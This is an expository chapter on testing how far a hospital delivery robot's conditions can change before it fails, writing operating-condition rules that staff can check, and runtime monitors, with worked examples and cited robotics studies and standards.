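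The standard should at least make results comparable. Qiao Bo, who convenes ISO's study group on legged robots, told *Economic Daily* (2026), in *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”*, that companies used to test in their own ways and their data didn't match. Part 2 of the same series, ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots*, is more relevant to the wheeled robot in the corridor. It provides tests for how accurately and repeatably an indoor robot reaches a position, and how well it detects and avoids obstacles. Part 1 covers rated speed and stopping, according to Part 3 (ISO, 2021).

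Other standards set a pass mark without showing how far a robot exceeds it. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, require a maximum stable walking speed of at least 1 metre per second on level ground without a load, and a 90% success rate at grasping rigid objects with one arm. E Lei, who led work on the motion control section, told *Beijing Daily* (2026), in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, that these figures are minimums. A hospital that sees only the pass certificate can't tell whether the robot's top speed is 1 or 3 metres per second.

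### Changing one factor at a time

In a one-factor sweep, testers change one condition in steps and hold everything else constant. Suppose the hospital's robot drives at 1 metre per second and starts to brake 1.25 metres from a person standing still. If it brakes at $b$ metres per second squared, it needs $1/(2b)$ metres to stop. The hospital tests it on increasingly slippery floors.

| Braking (m/s²) | Closest approach | Robustness score |
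|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.75 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.9 | 0.69 m | 0.19 m |
| 0.8 | 0.63 m | 0.13 m |
| 0.7 | 0.54 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.6 | 0.42 m | −0.08 m |

The score reaches zero when braking falls to 0.67, so the floor can reduce the robot's braking by a third before the robot breaks the rule. Testers should continue until the robot fails, with a dummy in place of the person, because anyone who stopped after the first two rows of the table and extended them in a straight line would put the limit at 0.55. At that level, the robot would stop only 0.34 metres from the person.

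People are often wrong about which factor to worry about. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned policy that controlled a robot arm and had trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations of grasping. Its success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% when the table's height changed by a few centimetres, but hardly changed when a person stood close. One might expect the person to cause more trouble, since the demonstrations had varied the positions of objects.

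### Searching for failures automatically

Sweeps by hand become slow when many things vary at once, such as a visitor's starting point, walking speed and moment of turning. Falsification automates the search, usually in simulation:

1. Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic and set a range for everything the search may vary.
2. The program picks a combination, simulates a run and computes its robustness score.
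3. It uses the scores so far to pick another combination that is likely to score lower.
4. It stops when a score falls below zero or when it has used up its allowance of simulations.

Suppose a simulated visitor walks past the corridor robot and the run scores 0.30. The score falls to 0.14 if the visitor turns towards the robot, to 0.03 if the visitor turns later, and to −0.02 if the visitor also walks faster. If runs were only marked pass or fail, the first three would all pass, and the program would have no basis for favouring later turns.

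*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools. The tools are tested on models that include an automatic gearbox, a pacemaker and an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. The jet's altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds, and the tools vary its initial roll, pitch and yaw. One tool, ARIsTEO, builds a fast approximation of a slow simulator, searches it for failures, and then checks each one on the original. Another, ATheNA, lets engineers combine the robustness score with their own measure of danger. Both could run up to 1,500 simulations per search. One of the organisers then checked that the submitted inputs broke the requirements. A hospital that receives a list of simulated failures could similarly ask the maker to reproduce some of them on the robot.

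The ranges in the first step need to be chosen carefully. If they include people running at 6 metres per second, the search may find a collision that hospitals don't need to worry about, but if they stop at a slow walk, the search won't test what happens when a nurse runs to an emergency.

A single failure also doesn't show where the safe conditions end. If the robot either always works or always fails at a given light level, testers can find the limit by repeated halving. For example, if it works at 400 lux and fails in darkness, they test it at 200, then at 100 or 300, and so on. Six tests narrow the limit to a band about 6 lux wide. But if the robot fails one run in ten even in good light, a single unlucky run can send the search in the wrong direction. Testers then have to estimate a success rate at each level. Concentrating runs near the limit helps most to locate it, because runs in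 bright light nearly all succeed and runs in the dark nearly all fail.

### ROBOGATE's map of a failure boundary

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) applies this idea to simulated arms that pick up and place objects. The arms follow a fixed script, not a learned policy. Kim defines the *failure boundary* as the conditions in which the robot succeeds half the time.

For a Franka Panda, an arm with a two-finger gripper, the study varied eight conditions: friction (0.05 to 1.2), the object's mass (0.05 to 2 kilograms), size, shape, centre of mass and placement, the number of obstacles, and random error in the arm's joint positions. The first stage spread 10,000 runs evenly over the ranges. The program then found the band of each continuous quantity in which 30% to 70% of runs succeeded, and a second stage of 10,000 runs sampled only those bands. Kim also ran 10,000 simulations on each of three arms with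 suction grippers. The paper reports a total of over 40,000 runs, and those it lists add up to 50,000.

The Panda succeeded in 33.3% of runs in the first stage and 63.9% in the second. Kim used the results of both stages to estimate the value of each quantity at which the success rate crosses 50%.

| Quantity | 50% limit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.492 | 0.450 to 0.545 |
| Object mass | 0.422 kg | 0.097 to 0.747 kg |
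| Joint position error | 0.010 rad | 0.0004 to 0.020 rad |

Only the friction limit is precise. The interval for mass covers almost an eightfold range, which Kim attributes to interactions with other quantities, since a heavy object is much harder to hold when it is slippery. Kim therefore fitted a boundary for the two together, giving the friction $\mu^*$ that an object of mass $m$ kilograms needs for a 50% success rate:

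$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419m}{3.691-1.400m}$$

A 0.1-kilogram object needs a friction of 0.43, and a 1-kilogram object needs 0.82 (the paper's text gives 0.62, but that doesn't follow from its formula). Above about 1.4 kilograms, no friction in the tested range is enough.

Based on these results, Kim suggests operating limits for the Panda, including friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kilograms. An object of 0.9 kilograms with a friction of 0.5 satisfies both, but its chance of success is only about 35% under Kim's fitted model. Even on the model's boundary between success and failure, half of all attempts fail. Kim's test for approving a robot requires a 92% success rate, and under the same model an object of just 0.1 kilograms would need a friction of 1.11 to reach it. Deployers should ask what success rate a limit corresponds to.

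The limits also depend on the other conditions in the sample. The second stage left out many of the hardest combinations, so adding its runs raised the Panda's overall success rate from 33.3% to 48.6%. A different mix of obstacles and joint errors would also have changed the friction level at which the Panda succeeded in 50% of runs.

Kim's risk model ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model fitted only to runs from the first stage. The better model was also fitted to twice as many runs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from focusing on the boundary.

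The kind of failure changed along with the failure rate. The Panda's most common failure was running out of time at low friction, and hitting something above a friction of about 0.77. A late tray and a collision are very different problems for a hospital, so a single margin for "failure" may hide the margin for the kind of failure that matters to it.

Kim did not test any of these limits on hardware, but plans 500 runs on a physical Panda to test whether the boundary formula's numerical values hold there or only its general shape.

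### Estimating the damage from edited images

*Predictive red teaming* estimates how a change in the surroundings will affect a policy without running the robot in those surroundings. The method by Majumdar and colleagues, RoboART, works from camera images:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary runs.
2. Have an image-editing model change one factor, such as the colour of the light, and have a second model discard poor edits.
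3. Feed each edited image to the policy's neural network and measure how far the network's internal representation of it lies from those of ordinary images.
4. Count the share of edited images whose distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is one minus this share.

The policy's known success rate determines the threshold. If the policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary runs, the threshold is the value that about 35% of ordinary images exceed. If 80% of the images exceed it after the program turns the lighting blue, the predicted success rate in blue lighting is 20%.

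Majumdar and colleagues tested the predictions on two policies for grasping objects. They changed twelve factors, covering lighting, table colour, table height, a nearby person and four distracting objects, and ran each policy at least 20 times per factor, for more than 500 physical runs. The predicted success rates were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The predicted ranking of the factors, from most to least harmful, had correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with the real ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match.

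They describe these errors as roughly within the noise of estimates from 20 trials, which seems right for the first policy but generous for the second. When the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 trials is off by about 9 percentage points on average, so noise could account for nearly all of the first error but only about half of the second.

An error of 19 points is far too large for a hospital that wants to know whether 1% or 3% of deliveries will fail. But the maker can still use the order of the factors to decide what to test or fix first. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of new training data in each of the three conditions where one policy was predicted to perform worst. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under light and table colours that the new data didn't include.

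They also ran the detector on real camera images of the changed scenes. The average errors were 20 and 21 points, with only about 20 images per factor. Before the robot makes any night deliveries, a hospital could let the maker record images on the ward at night and check how many exceed the threshold. The maker would have to do the checking because the method needs access to the network's internals. How well the method works for a robot that drives down corridors would be unknown until someone tested it on one.

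The method cannot detect a factor that leaves the image unchanged. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that becomes heavier but looks the same. The edits also have flaws, such as shadows that do not move when the light changes.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that simulates the whole run. The team trained a video-generating model to show what a two-armed robot's cameras would see after each movement. The policy reacts to the generated video, the model generates the next part, and people judge whether the robot succeeded. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 physical runs. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the system correctly predicted that unfamiliar toys in the scene would reduce the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar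 object to pick up the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though over only a handful of conditions, and the predicted rates were too low.

The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana. Other scenes were edited to include hazards. In one, a simulated robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand. In another, a robot told to close a laptop shut it on a pair of scissors. The team repeated these scenes with physical props and saw the same behaviour. But the simulated runs lasted only eight seconds and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, so the system could not yet simulate a delivery that takes several minutes.

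### When a measured margin misleads

Varying one condition at a time misses failures that occur only when two conditions change together. On the damp floor, where the robot brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared, it stops about 0.63 metres from the person and keeps the half-metre rule. If a crowded corridor makes it react 0.2 seconds later on a dry floor, it travels 0.2 metres further and stops 0.55 metres away, which also keeps the rule. With both changes, it stops 0.43 metres away and breaks the rule.

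Testers can vary factors together, as Kim did, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight factors with five levels each have 390,625 combinations. Testing every pair of factors at every pair of levels takes at most 700 runs, but can miss failures that occur only when three factors change together. A hospital might do better to test the worst plausible conditions at once, with a damp floor, a full tray and a corridor full of visitors. If the robot keeps a comfortable margin in that test, it will probably cope with milder combinations too, as long as each factor only makes its task harder.

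Testers can't vary a factor they haven't thought of, and some known factors have no agreed test. *A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments* (2026) reports that researchers testing legged robots on moving platforms mostly devise their own limited motions, and it names only one study on a real vessel as a rare exception. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to define stability on an accelerating surface. A robot that has passed every test on stairs and slopes may therefore never have been tested on something like a lift that starts with a jerk. Trials on the ward partly address this because they include the real lift, polish and lighting, whether or not anyone listed them. But they cover only present conditions, so they can't show how much any of these factors could change before the robot fails.

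A learned policy may also fail abruptly between two tested points. In *LIBERO-PRO*, a study Kim cites, models' success rates on simulated tasks fell from over 90% to near zero after changes such as moved objects or reworded instructions. The robustness score may give no warning of such a drop. Robot A keeps 0.9 metres from people at 51 lux but may drive straight at them at 49, so its score would go from 0.4 to below zero without passing through the values between. A falsification program that relies on falling scores would have no gradual decline to guide it to the failure.

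Testing at random points helps find narrow bands of conditions in which a robot fails. Suppose the robot fails in a band that covers 5% of the range of light levels, perhaps because the lamps flicker at that setting. Ten evenly spaced tests have about a 50% chance of hitting the band, while 59 tests at random levels have a 95% chance. A much narrower band could take thousands of tests to find, which is practical in a simulator but hardly on a hospital ward.

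Margins measured in simulation may be wrong for the physical robot. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on testing robots. Of the 59 that focused on the test environment, 43 dealt mainly with simulation and 13 with the real world. The review lists friction, deforming materials and sensor noise among the things that simulators reproduce poorly, and ROBOGATE's most precise limit is for friction.

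Kim also reports that a vision-language-action model succeeded in 97.65% of tasks in the simulator that matched its training data, but in none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios. Six other models also failed all 68, while a scripted controller completed every one. Kim concludes that success on academic benchmarks doesn't predict readiness for industry. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the failures, because the scenes, objects and camera views differed between the simulators as well as the physics. The scripted controller's success shows that the tasks were possible, but it doesn't rule out a fault in how the test passed camera images to the models, because the controller presumably needs no images.

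Learned simulators need similar scrutiny. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) warns that a model that replays recorded runs realistically may still evaluate policies poorly, because it must also reproduce how often they succeed and fail. *RoboWorld* (2026) edited images to place robots in eight settings, including an operating room and a mine tunnel, and found that its scores for different policies had a correlation of 0.97 with an existing leaderboard of real-world results. But nobody had run the robots in a real mine, so the correlation shows only that the policies ranked in nearly the same order in the simulated mine as in ordinary rooms. It would be just as high if the simulator had missed everything that makes mines difficult.

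The best reply is to use simulation to decide where to test, then measure the limit on the physical robot. The order of factors seems to carry over to the physical robot better than the success rates do, at least for the robot arms in the experiments by Majumdar, Choromanski and their colleagues. If the simulated limit for the corridor robot is a braking rate of 0.67 metres per second squared, the hospital can wet a strip of floor, set up a dummy and make repeated runs at around 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the robot comes too close to the dummy at 0.7, the hospital should base its instructions to the cleaners on that result, not the simulated limit.

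## Writing operating conditions that people can check

A cleaner can't tell by looking at a corridor whether the robot will brake there at more than 0.67 metres per second squared. Somebody has to turn that limit into a condition staff can check before they send the robot out, such as "the floor is dry". Most of the vocabulary for writing such conditions comes from work on road vehicles.

### From roads to hospital corridors

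SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, defines the *operational design domain* as the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function", which may include the place, weather, time of day or traffic. ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and research institutes, quotes this definition in its concept paper for OpenODD, a format that lets computers read and compare domains. The paper warns against confusing the domain, which describes what the system should be able to handle, with the conditions the vehicle actually meets. ASAM (2025) has since released version 1.0 of the format, which lets people write a domain as a spreadsheet.

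ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), groups operating conditions under three headings, which are scenery (whatever is fixed in place), environmental conditions (including light and network connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Whoever writes the domain must give an objective measurement for every condition. For example, a domain might exclude rain of 2.5 millimetres an hour or more. Conditions can also depend on one another, so a vehicle might be limited to 70 kilometres per hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. BSI, the British standards body, publishes a practical guide (2025) to writing domains in this way.

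The hospital's list might look like this:

| Class | Condition for staff | Measurement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Level ward corridors without glass doors | Corridor at least 2 m wide |
| Environment | Dry floor, night lights on | Braking of at least 0.8 m/s², light of at least 60 lux |
| Dynamic elements | No crowd | At most five people within 10 m of the robot |

Before deployment, the hospital should compare the maker's list with its own site. In an example from ASAM, a city expects dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The designers of an automated car planned for medium traffic, no cyclists, sun and rain, so the car may not drive itself there. The deployer can also write its own list first. ISO suggests that a city council could put a domain into its procurement specification, and a hospital could do the same in a tender for delivery robots.

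Other fields have had to add to the list of operating conditions used for road vehicles. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, point out that a farm machine usually drives to do another job, such as threshing, and that this job affects its speed and route. They therefore add a layer for the work process to a six-layer model developed for cars. They also review a mining guideline that covers dust, terrain and machine states such as reversing, and a NATO standard for estimating the probability that a vehicle will get across a given piece of ground.

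For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency extends the idea to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026). The counterpart for autonomous ships is the "operational envelope". For indoor mobile robots, the closest equivalent is the "specified operating environment" that manufacturers document under R15.08.

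### What happens to anything the list leaves out

A *restrictive* list of operating conditions allows only what it names, while a *permissive* list allows everything it doesn't rule out. Suppose the hospital's restrictive list reads "Wards 1 to 6, dry vinyl floors, at most five people nearby", and a permissive one reads "anywhere except wet floors and crowds". If builders cover a corridor with plastic sheeting, the robot stays in its dock under the restrictive list, because sheeting isn't a vinyl floor, but under the permissive list it drives onto a surface that nobody has tested.

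A permissive list can also come to allow new conditions without anyone deciding that it should. In an example from ASAM, the vocabulary behind a domain has four grades of rain, from low to thunderstorm. If somebody later adds "cloudburst", a permissive domain that doesn't mention it will include it, even though nobody has redesigned or retested the vehicle, whereas a restrictive domain will still exclude it. ASAM leans towards restrictive lists as the default but considers permissive ones useful for describing wide domains.

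Restrictive lists are hard to write because nobody can name everything. If the hospital's list doesn't mention Christmas trees, anyone reading it literally would have to stop deliveries while a tree is up. General terms help because, under ISO's rules, naming a broad category includes everything within it, so "free-standing objects at least 30 centimetres tall" would cover the tree. But a hospital that writes "people" has also accepted toddlers sitting on the floor and patients with drip stands, so the maker should have tested the robot with both.

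In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) choose a restrictive form and reduce the work with templates of default values, so the user states only what differs. A maker could supply a similar template for hospitals, though staff would have to check that its defaults were right for their wards.

Everyday language can leave it unclear whether conditions missing from a list are allowed. A notice that says "no wet floors" sounds like a complete list of what to avoid, so a porter will probably assume that sheeting is fine. The hospital can prevent this by printing the default on the notice: "If you see something that isn't on this list, don't send the robot."

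### Conditions that staff can judge

A condition is intuitive if staff can observe it, agree on whether it holds, and act on it. A porter can see whether a floor is dry, but would need an instrument to check "friction above 0.49", one of the limits that Kim's simulations suggested for a robot arm. The measurement would depend on the robot's wheels as well as the floor.

"Dry floor" is also less exact, since a freshly polished dry floor may be more slippery than a damp one without fresh polish. Engineers can connect the two conditions by measuring the robot's braking on every type of floor in the building. If it brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared or better on all the dry ones, "dry" is a good enough rule. If it brakes less than that on fresh polish, the list needs another condition, such as "not polished since yesterday", which staff can check in the cleaning log. ISO allows different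 levels of detail for different readers, but requires that the driver or dispatcher can understand the domain.

It is easy to overestimate how well staff agree. Suppose two porters separately judge the same corridor on 100 occasions. Both call it dry 80 times and both call it wet ten times. They disagree on the other ten, each calling the floor wet five times. They agree 90% of the time, but two people who each said "dry" at random 85% of the time would agree about 75% of the time. When one porter calls the floor wet, the other calls it dry a third of the time.

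ASAM requires every condition to have a yes-or-no boundary, and staff need one they can see. "At most five people between the robot and the next door" will produce fewer arguments than "no crowd". "No wet-floor sign" is easier to check than "dry floor" because one cleaner judges the floor and everyone else looks for the sign. But it doesn't cover a spilled drink that nobody has reported, so the hospital may want both conditions.

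Staff also need a way to respond when a condition isn't met. If the floor is wet, they can wait, dry it or carry the tray themselves. A porter can't fix worn wheels, so checking them belongs on the maintenance schedule. The floor at the far end of the route may become wet after the robot has left, and a porter at the dock can't see it. Someone at that end has to report it, or the robot has to detect it.

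### Deriving conditions from hazards

The oldest way to find conditions is to ask experts what could go wrong. For the hospital, the analysis might go as follows:

1. List the harms, such as hitting a patient or delivering antibiotics late.
2. For each harm, list the circumstances that could cause it. A wet floor lengthens braking, and a scanner may miss a glass door.
3. Measure how far each circumstance can go before the robot fails.
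4. Choose a sign that staff will notice before that limit.
5. Write short scenarios and check that the list allows or excludes each one as intended.

The mining guideline that Felske and colleagues review starts with unwanted events, such as a vehicle hitting a person, and uses storyboards of situations such as a blind approach. Their own framework for farm machines calls for repeatedly comparing the operational design domain with scenarios until the two are consistent. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) also links the causes of risk to the operational design domain.

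Experts should consider what happens if the robot cannot continue. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its domain and calls a remote driver. If the connection then fails, neither may be able to bring the car to a safe stop. They therefore propose limiting the domain to conditions in which the vehicle can still reduce the risk by itself. A hospital robot might be able to drive through a narrow passage beside a fire exit, but it would block the exit if it broke down there, so the operating conditions should exclude the passage.

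A hazard analysis can explain why each condition is there, which helps when someone wants to relax one. But it covers only the hazards the experts thought of.

### Deriving conditions from records

Christensen and colleagues start from operating data. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the conditions at that moment, for example the light level and the number of people nearby. Their program places a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$ on each recorded point, with a value of 1 at the point and close to 0 far away. It combines them into an overall score for any condition $x$:

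$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

If two recorded deliveries give a new condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A condition is inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold.

To choose the threshold, engineers set aside some records and decide what share of ordinary conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they accept 10% and have set aside 99 deliveries, they would use the tenth-lowest score. At 40 deliveries a day, this could mean holding back four ordinary deliveries daily. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee requires that future conditions resemble the recorded ones. If engineers know of conditions that must be excluded, the program shrinks the nearby functions until those conditions score below a set limit.

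A domain with a simple shape can include conditions that never occurred. Suppose the hospital's robot has worked among up to 20 people in bright daylight, and in nearly empty corridors at 60 lux. Separate limits of "at most 20 people" and "at least 60 lux" would also allow 20 people at 60 lux, a combination in which the robot has never worked. If the recorded conditions are plotted as points, their *convex hull* is the shape a rubber band would form around them. It is tighter than separate limits but can still include gaps between groups of points.

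Christensen and colleagues tested this on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with one region of conditions removed. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after they entered points from the region as known exclusions. In a separate test with the full data, over 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the known domain. But with a 10% budget it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the domain for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the records didn't cover large parts of either domain.

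Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows where data are dense, rather than where operation is safe. If porters have sent the robot through crowds for a year and it has often bumped into people, crowds will be inside the domain unless someone marks those runs as exclusions. Staff also can't read the resulting shape as they would a rule on a noticeboard. The hospital could have software evaluate it, or approximate it with a short rule that includes dependencies between conditions, such as "at most two people nearby when the night lights are on".

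### Modelling how often conditions occur

The hospital cannot work out from a hazard analysis or a list of limits how many deliveries a rule would stop. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) adds probabilities to such a list, mainly so that testers can match their test cases to the conditions of use.

Estimating how often a set of conditions will hold is hard because the conditions depend on each other. Suppose the floor is wet on 10% of the hospital's deliveries and the corridor is crowded on 6%. Requiring a dry floor and no crowd excludes 16% of deliveries if wet floors and crowds never coincide, but only 10% if every crowded corridor is also wet. Wiesbrock asks experts how often each condition occurs and how one condition affects another, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then computes a full set of probabilities consistent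 with both. He demonstrates the approach on automatic train operation, where the conditions include weather, track, signals and road crossings.

This is easier than asking experts how likely every combination is, but the accuracy of the output depends on how well they describe the dependencies. The hospital can check that description against delivery records. If the records show that 1% of deliveries meet both a wet floor and a crowd, the rule excludes 15% of deliveries.

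### What robots that handle objects need

A vehicle's list of operating conditions mostly describes where the vehicle drives and what it encounters. If the hospital's robot had an arm that put medicines on shelves, the list would also have to cover what the arm picks up and touches.

| Subject | Possible condition |
|---|---|
| Payload | Boxes of up to 400 grams, with the weight on the label |
| Tool | Two-finger gripper with the maker's rubber pads |
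| Object type | Rigid, dry boxes, no bags or bottles |
| Contact | Places boxes on open shelves, never hands them to people |
| Instructions | Only tasks on the robot's menu |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that the rules for cars don't transfer directly to general-purpose robots, because these robots receive open-ended instructions, handle objects whose properties are uncertain, and make and break contact as they work. They also lack a response that is always safe, since even stopping can be dangerous. An arm that stops while holding a heavy box above a patient still endangers the patient, so the list of operating conditions should say where the arm may carry things as well as how much they may weigh.

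*The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026) formalises these conditions as a scope, which consists of the types of task, environment and robot, a model of the physics, and the range of values for which engineers trust that model. If an estimated value, such as an object's friction, falls outside its range, the framework gives no verdict. A scope is a restrictive list with numbers, and someone still has to put those numbers into terms that staff can understand.

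Some papers already state limits on object types in plain words. The usage guide in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that the robot can't yet reliably perceive how an object is oriented, which is why many of its demonstrations use coloured balls. The robot can still handle asymmetric objects if people can make assumptions about how they are first placed. A deployer could turn this into a rule that staff can follow immediately, such as allowing balls to lie anywhere but requiring anything with a handle to go on an outline painted on the table.

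The space a robot arm needs can be estimated from recorded runs. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) divides the workspace into one-centimetre cubes and maps how often the robot and its load occupied each one in 37 to 89 successful runs of each skill. A hospital could mark the outline of the occupied space with tape and tell staff to keep the area clear. The tape should leave a margin, because a cube that stayed empty in 37 independent runs could still be occupied in up to 7.8% of future runs, by the zero-failure formula.

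### A rule with a price

Suppose the hospital has records of 10,000 deliveries, of which 200, or 2%, failed. The floor was dry and the corridor uncrowded on 8,500 of them, and 34 of those failed. The failure rate is therefore 0.4% when both conditions hold and about 11% (166 of 1,500) when they don't.

Staff will sometimes misjudge the conditions. If they wrongly admit a fraction $e$ of the outside cases, and those cases are typical, the failure rate among admitted deliveries is

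$$r(e)=\frac{34+166e}{8500+1500e}$$

If staff admit a tenth of the deliveries that fall outside the conditions, 150 more go ahead and about 17 of those fail, which raises the failure rate to about 0.6%. The rate would reach 1% if staff admitted about a third of them. A simple rule can therefore still work when staff are sometimes careless. But the cases they miss may be worse than average. A thin film of water, for example, is hard to see and very slippery. If 30% of the 150 wrongly admitted deliveries failed, the rate would be 0.9%.

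The rule also leaves the porters to make 1,500 deliveries, 1,334 of which the robot would have completed. To see whether a simpler rule would do, suppose that the failures outside the conditions were 36 in 900 deliveries with only a wet floor, 90 in 500 with only a crowd, and 40 in 100 with both.

| Rule | Deliveries allowed | Failure rate | Porter trips per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10,000 | 2.0% | – |
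| Dry floor | 9,000 | 1.4% | 13 |
| No crowd | 9,400 | 0.7% | 4.6 |
| Dry floor, no crowd | 8,500 | 0.4% | 9 |

"No crowd" alone prevents most of the failures. Adding "dry floor" prevents another 36 but means giving up 900 trips, or 25 for each failure prevented. The hospital will probably drop the second condition if a failure only means a late tray, but giving up 25 trips is worth it to prevent a robot from sliding into a patient.

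The hospital should check its chosen rule on later deliveries, because an analyst who tries 50 rules on the same records will find some that look good by chance. In the same way, a maker that tests many versions of its software can find one that does well by chance.

### Are short rules good enough?

Short rules are useful because they describe when the robot will fail in terms the deployer already uses. A ward manager who knows that visitors will fill the corridor on Sunday afternoon can arrange on Friday for a porter to work then. An overall failure rate of 2% doesn't help with that decision, and neither does a proof whose assumptions include a braking rate. The hospital can also change its conditions, for example by moving the mopping to nine if the floor is wet at seven every morning.

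Critics can reply that a neural network may be sensitive to things no ward manager would think of. An expert writing a list would probably have left out the table height that ruined a policy's performance in the tests by Majumdar and colleagues. Tests of margins can find such factors, and the hospital can sometimes remove them, for instance by bolting the table down. The failure rate inside the conditions includes failures caused by any factors that remain. In the worked example, the rule does not account for 34 failures in 8,500 deliveries, and the hospital can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing their cause. This defence works for common failures, but 8,500 deliveries are far too few to show that the rule has left out nothing that could cause a serious injury.

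Another reply is to keep the rule complicated and make only its result simple. The NDS Association, which sets standards for navigation maps, describes a system in which a central server weighs road data, reports from the fleet and human judgment, then marks each road or lane as "allowed" or "prohibited". A hospital could similarly put a green or red light above each corridor. Staff could all read it the same way, even if the calculation behind it included dozens of factors. The light would be enough for the porter at the dock, but the ward manager would still need a rule in words to plan ahead, because a green light now gives no reason to expect one on Sunday.

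Narrow rules also forbid useful work, including the 1,334 lost deliveries. A conditional rule can often recover some of it. On a damp floor, the robot needs 0.71 metres to stop from full speed but only 0.18 metres from half speed. A "half speed on damp floors" rule might therefore recover many of the 900 deliveries that the "dry floor" rule excludes, although someone would have to test it first. Each exception makes the rule harder to remember, so a hospital with more than a handful should probably let the robot's software apply them and give staff a short version of the rule.

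Operating conditions also change over time. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) stresses that a domain is specific to one vehicle system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that changes in tools, calibration and human behaviour can invalidate earlier evidence. Even if the wording of a condition stays the same, its meaning may shift, because staff who have seen the robot cope with six people will soon stop calling six a crowd.

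The hospital can put a date and a software version on the list and retest after each update. It can also keep counting failures among deliveries that meet the conditions. In an average month, about 1,020 of its 1,200 deliveries will meet them, and about four of those should fail. If the true failure rate is still 0.4% and failures are independent, ten or more would occur in fewer than one month in a hundred. If that many do occur, the hospital has good reason to suspend the rule until it finds out what changed.

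## Detecting that a robot has left its operating conditions

Operating conditions protect people only if someone or something detects when the conditions no longer hold, including after the robot has left the dock. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks a robot while it runs and reports when a requirement or assumption fails. The robot then needs a *fallback*, an action it takes when it can't continue safely, such as stopping or handing over to a porter.

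### Conditions, novelty and failure

Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers have mostly developed monitors separately. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three categories by what they detect.

A *condition monitor* checks whether the listed operating conditions hold. The hospital's robot could measure the light, count the people within 10 metres and compare its laser scans with its stored map to detect when builders have moved a wall. Engineers can write these checks as simple rules and verify them. But each rule needs a sensor that reacts in time. If the robot averages its light readings over two seconds, it may drive two metres into a dark stretch of corridor before it raises an alarm. Grip is harder to monitor because the robot has to brake before it can compare the braking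 it commanded with the braking it achieved.

A *novelty monitor* checks for inputs that differ from the training data, including ones nobody listed in advance. It might react to plastic sheeting on the floor, but also to harmless new curtains. A *failure monitor* checks for signs that the policy is going wrong, either in its outputs or in the values inside its neural network. For example, a robot that keeps switching between two routes around a bed may be about to fail, even if the bed and corridor closely resemble those in its training data.

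Spotting novelty is usually called "out-of-distribution detection", but Dario and colleagues point out that many methods with this label use the network's internal values. They class these methods as failure monitors, because an alarm could mean either that the input was strange or that the network misread an ordinary one. A hospital that wants to know why its robot stopped should ask the maker which signals the monitor uses.

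### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The condition monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the planned approach. The novelty monitor compared four properties of each image, such as brightness and the number of edges, with their usual ranges in the training images. For the failure monitor, they recorded the network's internal values when it found runways correctly, grouped similar values and drew a box around each group. The monitor raised an alarm when new values fell outside every box.

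The network made mistakes on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated test images. The last column of the table follows from the paper's figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected needlessly | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Condition | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
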